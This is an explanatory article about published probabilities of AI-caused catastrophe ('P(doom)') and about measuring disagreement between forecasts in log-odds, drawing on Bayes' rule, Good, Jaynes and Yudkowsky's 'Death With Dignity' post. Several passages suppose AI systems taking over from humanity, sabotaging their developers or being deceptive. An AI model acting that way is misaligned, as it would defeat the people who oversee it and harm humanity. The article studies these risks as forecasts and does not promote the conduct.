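# Log-odds and disagreement in forecasts of existential risk from AI

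## What a probability of AI catastrophe states, and who gives which number

AI researchers, professional forecasters and philosophers have estimated the probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe. The term covers human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential or of its control over its own future. Their estimates range from far below one in a million to above 99%.

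People informally call such a number P(doom), with "P" for probability. The term began as shorthand among rationalists, a community of writers and programmers with an early interest in AI risk. The earliest known use seems to be a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on their forum, LessWrong. The term spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning publicly about AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* defines P(doom) as a best guess at the probability of a doomsday scenario, and notes that some speakers mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control.

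### Credence in something that can happen only once

A P(doom) is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by dividing the number of past fires by the number of houses, but nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe, because one has never happened.

Comparing a credence with a random draw can give it a definite meaning. A person with a credence of 10% in AI catastrophe thinks it as likely as drawing a red ball at random from an urn of 100 balls, 10 of them red. If 20 of the balls were red, she would think the draw more likely than the catastrophe. The comparison makes sense even for an event that can occur only once.

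Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed the view of probability as degree of belief in the 1920s and 1930s, used bets to measure credences. Your credence in an event is the price you think fair for a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens. No winner could collect on a bet on extinction, but bets still show why credences have to obey the rules of probability. Someone who gives 30% to catastrophe and 80% to no catastrophe would pay $1.10 for a pair of tickets of which exactly one will pay out, and so would lose ten cents whatever happens. Consistency is a weak requirement, though, because someone who gives catastrophe 1% and no catastrophe 99% meets it, as does someone who gives them 90% and 10%.

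Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, criticizes P(doom) because nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a track record of predicting one, so a percentage from a laboratory scientist implies expertise that does not exist. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, likewise objects that a figure such as 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to the claim around it.

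Critics are right that forecasts of AI catastrophe have no track record. Anyone can check a weather forecaster by seeing whether it rains on about a tenth of the days she gives a 10% chance of rain. A single forecast of a single event allows no such check, even afterwards, because 10% is compatible with either result. This is a reason to distrust the number, but people who distrust it still have credences. *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026) reports that Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind declined to give a probability of extinction, called such estimates "just guessing", and then said the risk was "not zero". Hinton gave a rough credence in a BBC interview of September 2026. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he said that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, but that 10% within a decade seemed not unreasonable and that it would be very foolish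 to assume 1%.

### Outcome, deadline and conditions

A bare P(doom) leaves at least three things unspecified. One is the outcome, which alone can change the number a great deal. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous computer science professor on the alignment team of a major AI laboratory gives 25% to human extinction by 2100 and 85% to permanent human disempowerment by then, meaning that people may survive but no longer decide what happens. The same person's odds are 1 to 3 for extinction and almost 6 to 1 for disempowerment. Paul Christiano, formerly head of alignment research at OpenAI, published a similar breakdown in April 2023. He put about 50%, the figure the press picked up, on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put about 20% each on extinction and on an AI takeover,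 which partly overlap.

Deadlines get lost easily. On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put this at above 10% "within the next decade", in the wording that Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* quotes. That means by 2036. He was answering a colleague who had spoken of "the end of the decade", and some writers ran the two together: both Shendruk and The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) give the 10% with a deadline of 2030. The slip matters. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would come to only about 4.4% by the end of 2030, and to 27% over thirty years. (Few forecasters think the risk is the same every year, which makes it harder still to translate one deadline into another.)

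A probability may also be conditional on an earlier event, usually someone building AI far beyond human ability. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will build it this century and a 40% chance of catastrophe if they do. She could honestly report either her conditional probability of 40% or her unconditional probability of 20%, which leaves out catastrophes from weaker systems.

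It is not always clear whether a speaker's probability is conditional on someone creating smarter-than-human AI. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of the development of smarter-than-human AI. Irving was until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. At least one public list of P(doom) figures records his number as conditional on someone creating such AI, but the sentence in the essay doesn't include that condition.

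A probability of catastrophe also depends on how people are expected to respond to the risk. Alex Turner, who used to work at Google DeepMind, gave a one in three chance of AI killing humanity within ten years and added "It depends on what we do next", according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*. A forecaster who expects governments to step in can give a low number and still agree with Turner about what happens if they don't.

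### Timelines and alignment difficulty

Two views most often influence a forecaster's number. One is the forecaster's timeline, a forecast of when AI of a stated, very high capability will exist. That capability is often superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at practically all intellectual work. Timelines matter most when the question's deadline is near. Someone convinced that superintelligence is forty years away should answer Hubinger's ten-year question with a number close to zero, however dangerous she expects the technology to be. Western Standard's *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'* quotes Hubinger as worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems), which he said is happening faster than Anthropic had thought. Bengio based his July 2023 estimate of about 20% on several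 inputs, among them a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity at scale. A short timeline can raise that second input too, since it leaves less time for safety research.

The other view concerns alignment difficulty, or how hard it is to make a highly capable AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. A forecaster who expects ordinary engineering to manage this can combine a very short timeline with a low P(doom). Christiano does not expect ordinary engineering to be enough. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him as expecting a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment. Hubinger wrote that researchers have no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and are not clearly on track to get one. Neel Nanda, who leads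 a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models, was more hopeful when he spoke to 80,000 Hours. He thought a portfolio of partial methods could show with fair confidence that early systems are not sabotaging their developers, and perhaps help with the next generation. "I don't think it's completely doomed", he said. Nanda nonetheless gives at least 10% for extinction. This looks like Hubinger's figure, but press reports of Nanda's include no deadline, so the two may agree or differ widely.

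### Some named estimates

Nanda's number comes from a series of filmed interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit, with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* adds that he called 10% "ridiculously high". Palisade concedes that its sample is not representative. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* explains that the filmmakers approached people through their own contacts, that those with something to say were most likely to accept, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Any table of famous numbers, including the one below, has a similar bias. Hinton appears twice because his number has come with different deadlines; the longer one is from The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential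 risk?*.

| Who | Number | Outcome as stated | Deadline as stated | Date and origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "P(doom)", not defined | None | Undated; second-hand, in Axios |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | None; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "P(doom)", not defined | None | Undated; second-hand, in Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | Human extinction | Three decades | 2024; second-hand, in The Conversation |
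| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | A decade | September 2026; BBC interview, quoted by NDTV |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | September 2025; said to Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | A decade | 8 September 2026; his own post on X |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AI Security Institute | About 50% | "We all die" | None | 3 October 2026; his own essay |
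| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | None in press reports | Autumn 2026; Palisade interview |

Only Hubinger's entry and Hinton's second entry come from the speaker's own recorded words and give both an outcome and a deadline clear enough for someone else to apply. Amodei's "really, really badly" could mean extinction or something much milder. Axios also gives his range as 10% to 25% for "a catastrophic outcome", which is no more definite. Lists that circulate online put LeCun below 0.01%, with a 2024 remark that such a catastrophe is less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. They also attach a hundred-year deadline to Yampolskiy's number.

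Hinton has answered the question often. In March 2023, when a CBS interviewer asked him for the probability of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and said it was somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", as *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* transcribes it. He later settled on 10–20%, but has applied it to different events. He has given it for extinction within three decades and, in TechSpot, for the chance that AI systems "will take over". In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he gives 20% for catastrophic harm within 20 years. Takeover should be at least somewhat likelier than extinction, since a takeover could leave survivors. Yet his number hardly changes between these events, which suggests he has a general level of alarm in mind and has not estimated each one separately. In June 2024 he also said that his independent impression was above 50%, and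 that he reached 10–20% by taking other people's opinions into account.

### September 2026

Until that month, these numbers circulated mostly among people who knew not to treat them as precise. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes that line, along with his claim that executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing for the press. Hubinger replied the same evening, giving his "above 10%" figure. Two days later Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post had over 150 million views.

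Hubinger had called the figure a personal view and said that the risk from existing models was low, but these qualifications were soon dropped. CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* attributed the 10% to Coxon, with a condition ("if we don't change the way things are going") that is not in the usually quoted line from Hubinger. Other readers suspected marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could kill all humans* (Abraham and Kalia, 2026) reports that within a week another former DeepMind researcher had joined the warnings, Amodei had called for slower development, and President Trump had dismissed the industry's calls for regulation as a "hoax".

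Part of the trouble was that AI labs and the public understood the same number differently. Axios observed that inside a lab, a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while the public heard it as they would a warning from Boeing's head of safety, before take-off, of a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Hinton seems to intend both meanings. He told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". In October he told the Guardian that the point of giving numbers is to say the risk is serious, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*.

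In a passage quoted by The Irish Times, Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, writes that predictions vary widely "because we are clueless". She concludes that we can learn little about the world from them. The variation is a good reason not to treat any one prediction as a measurement, but it doesn't support a low number over a high one. Véliz nevertheless thinks that forecasters with good records on other questions, who put extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, are probably closer to the truth.

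Less famous experts also disagree widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* describes a 2022 chart in which experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 run from 0.1% to 100%, spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Ignorance of the field can't fully explain the disagreement. Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, have read much the same papers, and both call any figure a wild guess. Yet Hinton says 10–20%, and if the online lists report LeCun's estimate correctly, his odds are more than a thousand times lower. The odds double at least 26 times between LeCun's estimate and Yampolskiy's 99.99%, a difference of at least 26 bits in log-odds.

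## How log-odds work and what they show about the gap between two forecasts

The 26 bits between LeCun's estimate and Yampolskiy's are a difference in log-odds, another way of writing a probability. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A forecaster who gives catastrophe a 20% chance has odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Log-odds, or logits, are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit is a doubling or halving of the odds. Odds of 1 to 4 are two halvings below even odds, so 20% is −2 bits, while 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, is +2 bits.

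With p for the probability and L for the log-odds, the conversions are:

- odds = p / (1 − p)
- L = log₂(p / (1 − p))
- p = 2^L / (1 + 2^L)

The last formula turns log-odds back into a probability. For −2 bits, 2^−2 is 0.25, and 0.25 divided by 1.25 is 0.2, or 20%.

| Probability of catastrophe | Odds | Log-odds (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −9.96 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.63 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −4.25 |
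| 10% | 1 to 9 | −3.17 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −2.00 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 70% | 7 to 3 | +1.22 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | +2.00 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +3.17 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | +6.63 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | +9.96 |

The log-odds scale is symmetrical around 50%. Stating the probability of survival instead of the probability of catastrophe only changes the sign of the log-odds, so the distance between two forecasts is the same whichever probability both forecasters use.

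### How evidence changes log-odds

Log-odds are useful because new evidence changes them by simple addition. Let H be the claim that a catastrophe will happen and E a new piece of evidence, and read the vertical bar as "given". Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, gives one equation for H and another for its negation:

- P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)
- P(not H | E) = P(not H) × P(E | not H) / P(E)

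Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E), the overall probability of seeing the evidence, which is often hard to judge. What remains is:

- new odds = old odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The fraction at the end is the Bayes factor. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

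- new log-odds = old log-odds + log₂(Bayes factor)

Evidence that is twice as probable if the claim is true adds one bit, whatever the forecaster believed before.

Alan Turing used this method for codebreaking in 1941. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good recalls telling him at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, that it was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem. Turing replied, "I suppose so". Turing called a factor of ten in the odds a ban and a tenth of a ban a deciban. One bit is 3.01 decibans. Good calls the logarithm of the Bayes factor the "weight of evidence" and compares it to weights in the two pans of a scale. The idea was already central to his book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), in which he called log-odds "plausibility".

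The physicist E. T. Jaynes adapted one of Good's examples in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft of chapter 4 of his *Probability Theory*. Of eleven machines that make widgets, ten produce one defective widget in six, and the eleventh produces one in three. Each machine fills its own large, unlabelled box, and an inspector picks one of the boxes. The odds that it came from the eleventh machine are 1 to 10, or −3.3 bits.

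She then tests widgets from the box. A defective widget is twice as probable if the box is bad (1/3 against 1/6), so it adds one bit. A sound widget has a Bayes factor of 0.8 (2/3 against 5/6), so it subtracts about a third of a bit. Jaynes supposes in *Testing binary hypotheses with binary data*, the published version of this passage, that five of the first twelve widgets are defective. Those five add 5 bits and the seven sound ones subtract about 2.3, which leaves the inspector at −0.6 bits, or a probability of roughly 40% that the box is bad.

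She can add up the results because the draws are independent once she knows which machine filled the box. Other evidence is often not independent in this way. If two newspapers report a laboratory accident and the second copied the first, the second report adds no evidence. In general, a forecaster has to calculate the Bayes factor for a second piece of evidence taking the first as already known. Jaynes warns against judging independence by physical causes alone. The apple crop doesn't affect the peach crop, but news of a bad apple harvest still changes what a sensible person expects of the peaches. Likewise, two AI researchers who never talk may issue warnings because both read about the same experiment. Treating the warnings as independent evidence would then count that experiment twice.

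### Distance as evidence

The same rule gives a natural way to measure disagreement. If one forecaster is at −2 bits and another at +1.2, the distance between them is 3.2 bits, which is the weight of evidence needed to move either forecaster to the other's position.

Forecasts of 20% and 70% correspond to odds of 1/4 and 7/3. The second is 9.3 times the first, so the distance between them is log₂(9.3), or 3.2 bits. Forecasts of 90% and 99% correspond to odds of 9 and 99, a ratio of 11, so the distance is 3.5 bits. Moving someone from 90% to 99% therefore takes slightly more evidence than moving them from 20% to 70%, although the first move is nine percentage points and the second is fifty.

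Good argued against using the difference in probability to measure how strongly evidence supports a claim. The rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and from 3/4 to 1 are equal differences, but the first takes 1.6 bits of evidence, while no finite amount of evidence could produce the second, because it ends in certainty. A rise of the same size from 0.9 is impossible, because it would end at 1.15.

In a 2023 exchange on LessWrong, one participant thought catastrophe was about 70% likely and that 20% was a very unreasonable estimate. Another replied that the two numbers are quite close in log-odds, and that an equally reasonable person could easily have gotten a bit or two of evidence from somewhere else.

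A forecaster needs about 3.2 bits of evidence to move from 20% to 70%. The first bit takes her to 33%, the second to 50%, and the remaining 1.2 bits to 70%. The same gap is 9.7 decibans. I. J. Good thought a deciban was about the smallest weight of evidence that human judgment can perceive, so by his estimate the gap is nearly ten times what a person can just notice.

The claim does hold if each person has seen evidence that the other hasn't. Suppose they both start at 43%. One finds evidence worth 1.6 bits for catastrophe, the other finds evidence worth 1.6 bits against it, and they end up at 70% and 20%. Each piece has a Bayes factor of only about 3. If they then shared their evidence, and the two pieces were independent, both would return to 43%.

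Whether 3.2 bits is a lot depends on where the evidence comes from. A medical test that detects 93% of cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people supplies that much with a single positive result. Jaynes's inspector would need about 27 draws from the bad box to collect the same amount. A defective widget gives her one bit, but most widgets are sound even in that box, so the average draw gives only 0.12 bits towards the right answer. In the case of AI, people disagree about the Bayes factors, and even about which observations count as evidence.

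Two equally careful people can also reach different odds by luck. Good describes an idealized experiment in which the weight of evidence follows a bell curve and favours the truth by 16 decibans (5.3 bits) on average. The result is above 28 decibans about one time in six, and below 4 about as often. Two people who started from the same odds and ran this experiment independently would end up more than 3.2 bits apart over half the time. This is better support for the LessWrong reply than the idea of a stray bit or two. At least when the evidence is this noisy, a gap of this size needn't mean that either person reasoned badly.

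You can't tell from the distance in bits where a disagreement came from. Two people may have seen the same evidence but started from different prior odds. If they also agree on every Bayes factor, the gap between them in bits will never close, because each new observation adds the same number of bits to both. If the forecasters at 20% and 70% both learn of something worth 5 bits in favour of catastrophe, they move to 89% and 98.7%. Evidence worth 5 bits against it would have moved them to 0.8% and 6.8%. In both cases they end up closer in percentage points but still 3.2 bits apart.

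The two forecasters can come closer in bits only if they learn different things or draw different conclusions from the same thing. If a laboratory's alignment method fails, the forecaster at 20% may be surprised and assign the failure a Bayes factor of 4, which takes her to 50%. The forecaster at 70% may have expected the method to fail whether or not a catastrophe is coming, and so stay at 70%. The gap would then shrink to 1.2 bits. A question whose answer would narrow the gap in this way is called a crux. Two people who want to settle a disagreement have more to gain from finding a crux than from reading more of what they both already accept.

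### Near 0% and 100%

Probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 have log-odds of minus and plus infinity. No finite Bayes factor can move a forecaster to either probability or away from it. Someone who really gave catastrophe a 0% chance could see it begin and still not change her forecast. People who say "zero" usually mean some small number, but they have to say which one before anyone can measure how far their forecast is from someone else's.

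For small probabilities, the chance that the event doesn't happen is nearly 1, so the odds nearly equal the probability. Each tenfold change in probability therefore shifts the log-odds by about log₂(10), or 3.3 bits. Going from 1% to 0.1% takes about 3.3 bits of evidence, and so does going from 0.1% to 0.01%. A probability of one in a million has log-odds of about −20 bits. The same pattern holds near 100%, so survival probabilities of 99% and 99.9% are also about 3.3 bits apart.

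Percentage points hide these differences. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, part of an online guide to mathematics, calculates that a fall from 11% to 10% is only 0.153 bits, while a fall from 1.1% to 0.1%, also one percentage point, is 3.5 bits. Jaynes says the difference between probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 means nothing to him. When he measured log-odds in decibels, which are the same size as Turing's decibans, he found that the difference between 30 and 40 decibels had a clear meaning after a little practice.

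This sensitivity is a drawback when forecasters give their numbers offhand. Yampolskiy's 99.99% is 3.3 bits above 99.9%, about the same as the distance between 20% and 70%. He may have considered 99.9% and rejected it as too low, or he may have meant only "almost certainly", in which case much of the 26-bit gap reflects his choice of words. LeCun's number is only an upper limit, so his actual credence could be many bits lower and the gap that much larger. A range in bits depends heavily on the most extreme forecasts, whose exact values are the hardest to take literally.

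### Close in evidence, far apart in action

Another objection to the LessWrong reply, and often a correct one, is that 20% and 70% call for different action, however close they are in log-odds. Suppose a government could eliminate the risk at a cost equal to 40% of what a catastrophe would destroy. The expected loss from doing nothing is the probability of catastrophe times the size of the loss. The precaution is therefore clearly worth buying at 70%, but not at 20%, where it costs twice the expected loss. It is worth buying at both 90% and 99%, although those forecasts are slightly further apart in log-odds than 20% and 70%.

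Two forecasts can be close in evidence without being close in expected loss. Bits measure how much someone would have to learn to move from one forecast to the other. Expected loss is proportional to the probability, so percentage points are the right measure for it. Whether to take a precaution also depends on what it costs. If it cost only 1% of the possible loss, forecasters at 20% and 70% would both buy it, while the disagreement between 0.5% and 5% would matter because only the forecaster at 5% would buy it.

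Good and Jaynes both kept the two measures apart. When the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld asked what to do with weight of evidence, Good told him to add it to the initial log-odds, then combine the final odds with utilities (numbers for how good or bad each outcome would be) to reach a decision. In Jaynes's widget example, the inspector rejects a box as soon as it is more likely bad than good, but accepts it only when she is at least 95% sure that it is good. Between these limits she keeps testing. Jaynes points out that probability theory can't determine these limits, because they depend on the cost of each kind of mistake and the cost of further tests.

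Distance in bits does matter to a decision when there is time to learn more. If the government in the example is at 20%, it needs 1.4 bits of evidence to reach 40%, where the precaution becomes worthwhile. An inquiry that could plausibly provide that much might be worth paying for before the government decides. If the government were at one in a million, the same inquiry almost certainly wouldn't change its decision. Good compares this to a judge who ends a case once the odds of guilt or innocence reach a million to one, because more evidence wouldn't be worth the time.

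Despite this objection, log-odds may still be the right scale for judging whether evidence could move someone to another person's view. But the objection does show that a disagreement can be important even if it is only three bits wide.

### Do people think in log-odds?

The participant who called the two numbers close also thought that human brains almost certainly work in log-odds. Jaynes made a milder suggestion, based on introspection, that plausibility behaves much as sensation does under the Weber–Fechner law. According to that law, people perceive a change in a stimulus such as loudness relative to its existing level, so sensation follows the logarithm of the stimulus.

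Psychologists have since found better evidence. Zhang and Maloney (2012), in *Ubiquitous Log Odds*, compared how people distort probabilities and frequencies in decisions, perception and movement, and found very similar patterns in all three. In one task, people estimated the percentage of black or white dots in a display, and the experimenters could compare each estimate with the true percentage. People tend to overestimate small percentages and underestimate large ones, so plotting their estimates against the true values gives a curve. On log-odds scales, the curve becomes roughly a straight line.

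The line has two parameters, which *Probabilistic Inference* sets out in a formula:

- log-odds of the estimate = γ × true log-odds + (1 − γ) × log-odds of the crossover point

The crossover point is the percentage that people get right on average, and γ is the slope. If γ is 1, there is no distortion. If γ is one half and the crossover point is 50%, the perceived log-odds are half the true log-odds, so 1% looks like 9% and 99% looks like 91%. *The bounded log-odds model of frequency and probability distortion* (2019) reports that experimenters can change both the slope and the height of the line, so neither parameter is a fixed feature of the mind.

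According to *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, people find it easier to tell 0.99 from 1 than 0.50 from 0.51, as one would expect if they were more sensitive near the ends of the probability scale. In a later experiment with 22 participants, *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* found the usual distortion in most of them but the opposite one in a few.

A straight line on a log-odds plot describes the answers without explaining them. In *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tried to explain them with a model in which the brain stores a proportion as a noisy signal, then makes its best guess from that signal and its prior expectations. They tested the model on dot judgments by 86 people from Zhang and Maloney's 2012 work and a 2020 follow-up. Models in which the signal was equally precise everywhere couldn't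 reproduce the typical distortion. Models in which it was more precise near 0 and 1 fit the data better. A log-odds scale has this property, but so do other scales.

The rival models included one from Zhang's own laboratory. *The bounded rationality of probability distortion* proposes that the mind does use log-odds, but only over a limited range. Tong and colleagues found that this model failed to account for how much people's answers vary from one trial to the next. Both accounts still put some limit on precision near 0 and 1. If there is such a limit, the claim that brains use log-odds is weakest for very small and very large probabilities, where log-odds and percentages differ most.

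Tong and colleagues also show how log-odds could arise from counting. If the brain represents each number of dots roughly by its logarithm, it can compare the two colors by subtracting the logarithm for white from the logarithm for black, which gives the log-odds of black. This is plausible for dots, but someone estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe has nothing to count. Nobody knows the right probability either, so distortion in these estimates can't be measured as it was in the dot experiments, where the right answers were known.

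The case for measuring disagreement in log-odds rests on Bayes' rule, so it holds whether or not the brain uses log-odds. The experiments bear on whether the number a person states accurately reflects what they believe. It is an open question whether people compress their credences about AI as they compress proportions of dots. If they do, with the same slope of one half, then forecasters who say 20% and 70% hold beliefs that are 6.4 bits apart.

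## Measuring reductions in risk in log-odds

Bits can also measure how much a piece of work would reduce the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, proposed this in "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", posted on LessWrong on 1 April 2022. He thought humanity was almost certain to die, and he wanted to give people who agreed with him a goal they could still make progress on.

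### The "Death With Dignity" post

Yudkowsky claimed that nobody had solved alignment or was on course to do so in time. Even if the most careful laboratories stopped, he expected a less careful one to destroy the world about a year later. He estimated that the chance of survival was so low that doubling it would only take it "from 0% to 0%", which is hard to find motivating. He suggested that people instead try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he measured in bits of humanity's log-odds of survival. A project that doubles a tiny chance of survival earns one bit, however tiny the chance.

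A bit of dignity lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by one bit. Doubling the chance of survival gains about one bit only when that chance is tiny. Raising it from 40% to 80% multiplies the odds of survival by six, a gain of about 2.6 bits.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with what he calls the logistic success curve, a phrase he had used in the title of a 2017 dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. The curve plots the probability of success against its log-odds. It is S-shaped, steepest at 50% and almost flat at both ends. He placed humanity in the "basement" at the lower end, where even an improvement of many bits in the log-odds hardly changes the probability.

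He also wanted to discourage wishful thinking. Someone who finds every realistic plan hopeless may assume that an obstacle doesn't exist, reasoning that everybody dies if it does. Yudkowsky complained that people do this repeatedly without keeping count. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each 20% likely to be true, is planning for a world with a probability of 0.8%. Someone who counts bits can keep working on the situation she believes she is in. If that belief later turns out to be too gloomy, the bits she has already gained might be enough for humanity to survive, though he warned readers not to rely on this.

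Because of the date, many readers couldn't tell how much of this he meant. The post ends with an imaginary reader asking whether it is all an April Fools' joke, and Yudkowsky answering "Why, of course!" After checking with Yudkowsky, a colleague at MIRI explained in the comments that the joke consisted of the title and that last answer. MIRI had not adopted such a strategy or given up on reducing the risk, but the pessimism was sincere. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a response to the post, Ladish recalled hearing Yudkowsky say nearly all of it on other days.

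Yudkowsky rounded his estimate to "0%" and didn't give the unrounded figure. One reader had no idea whether he meant something like 0.1, 0.001 or 0.00000001. The first and last of these are about 23 bits apart, so Yudkowsky left his own position on the scale almost completely open in the post where he proposed the unit. The MIRI colleague said he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's number were as low as one in a billion.

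### The same success at 20% and at 99%

One commenter disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its wording, but wanted to keep bits as the unit. He thought people with very different views of the overall risk could more easily agree that some work reduces the risk by one bit than that the work halves it.

His example starts with one forecaster who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and another who puts it at 99%. Researchers then solve a problem that both consider extremely important by finding a practical way to interpret what an AI model has learned about the world, even where its concepts are alien to people. The method also suggests how to approach other hard problems. The optimist's estimate might fall from 20% to 10%, and the pessimist's from 99% to 98%.

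| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 20% → 10% | 99% → 98% |
| Fall in percentage points | 10 | 1 |
| Fall relative to the starting risk | 50% | about 1% |
| Odds of catastrophe | 1/4 → 1/9 | 99 → 49 |
| Fall in log-odds | 1.2 bits | 1.0 bits |

The two people's estimates of the discovery's value are nearly the same in bits, though they look different in percentages. They still disagree about how likely humanity was to be doomed before the discovery. The commenter thought that most real disagreements about the value of alignment work were of this kind.

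His numbers illustrate such a case, but he made them up, and Yudkowsky's post suggests that people also disagree about the number of bits. Yudkowsky wrote that Chris Olah's research on the inner workings of neural networks would at best lead to a speculative warning that managers would find reasons to ignore. Someone who expects the research to reveal a deceptive system in time to fix it assigns the research more bits than Yudkowsky does, whatever her P(doom).

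Another commenter explained the idea with a combination lock in the dark. Two people trying to open it can't see how many dials it has. If they learn that the first digit is 3, they have gained log₂(10), or 3.3 bits. They can agree on this even if one thinks there are three dials, with 6.6 bits still to find, and the other thinks there are ten, with almost 30 to go. On either view, a single guess at the combination is now ten times as likely to work. The commenter suggested that training AI systems on human feedback might be such a digit. Developers who use it don't have to specify by hand what the system should aim for, and a pessimist can call that progress while still expecting to die of the remaining problems.

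The illustration works only while success is unlikely. If only one digit is still unknown, learning it raises the chance of opening the lock from 10% to 100%, an infinite gain in log-odds from the same 3.3 bits of information.

### A model with an unknown threshold

The commenter with the 20% and 99% example also sketched a model that would explain why a piece of research could be worth the same number of bits to everyone. Suppose humanity survives if the quality of its alignment research, Q, ends up above some threshold T. Nobody can predict Q exactly, so it has a probability distribution around a central value m. Let that distribution be logistic, which looks like the familiar bell curve with somewhat fatter tails, and let s be its spread. Then:

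- P(survival) = P(Q > T) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m − T)/s))
- odds of survival = e^((m − T)/s)
- log-odds of survival, in bits = (m − T) / (s × ln 2)

Work that raises m by one unit adds 1 / (s × ln 2) bits. This amount doesn't depend on the threshold, so two people who disagree about where the threshold is can still agree on how much the work adds. The result is the same if the uncertainty is about the threshold rather than the research, because only the gap between them matters.

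If we choose units of research quality so that each adds exactly one bit, the optimist at 20% expects research to end up 2 units above the threshold, and the pessimist at 99% expects it to fall 6.6 units short. One more unit lowers the optimist's estimate to 11.1% and the pessimist's to 98.0%, close to the numbers in the example.

This works only if both people have the same spread s. If the pessimist is surer of her forecast and her spread is half as wide as the optimist's, each unit of quality is worth twice as many bits to her.

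The logistic shape matters even more. Take research that moves the optimist from 20% to 10%, which is 1.2 bits, and suppose the pessimist has the same uncertainty about research quality and differs only on the threshold. What the research is worth to her then depends on the shape of the uncertainty they share:

| Shape of the uncertainty | Pessimist moves from 99% to | Reduction in bits |
|---|---|---|
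| Logistic | 97.8% | 1.2 |
| Normal (the bell curve) | 97.0% | 1.6 |
| Cauchy (very heavy tails) | 98.9% | 0.08 |

The tails of a normal distribution fall off faster and faster, so a step of a given size towards the middle raises the log-odds more the further out it starts. In a Cauchy distribution, extreme results are fairly common, so the pessimist's 1% comes mostly from freak outcomes, which a bit more ordinary research hardly makes more likely. A pessimist who thinks humanity's only hope is a big surprise may find this closer to her view than the logistic curve.

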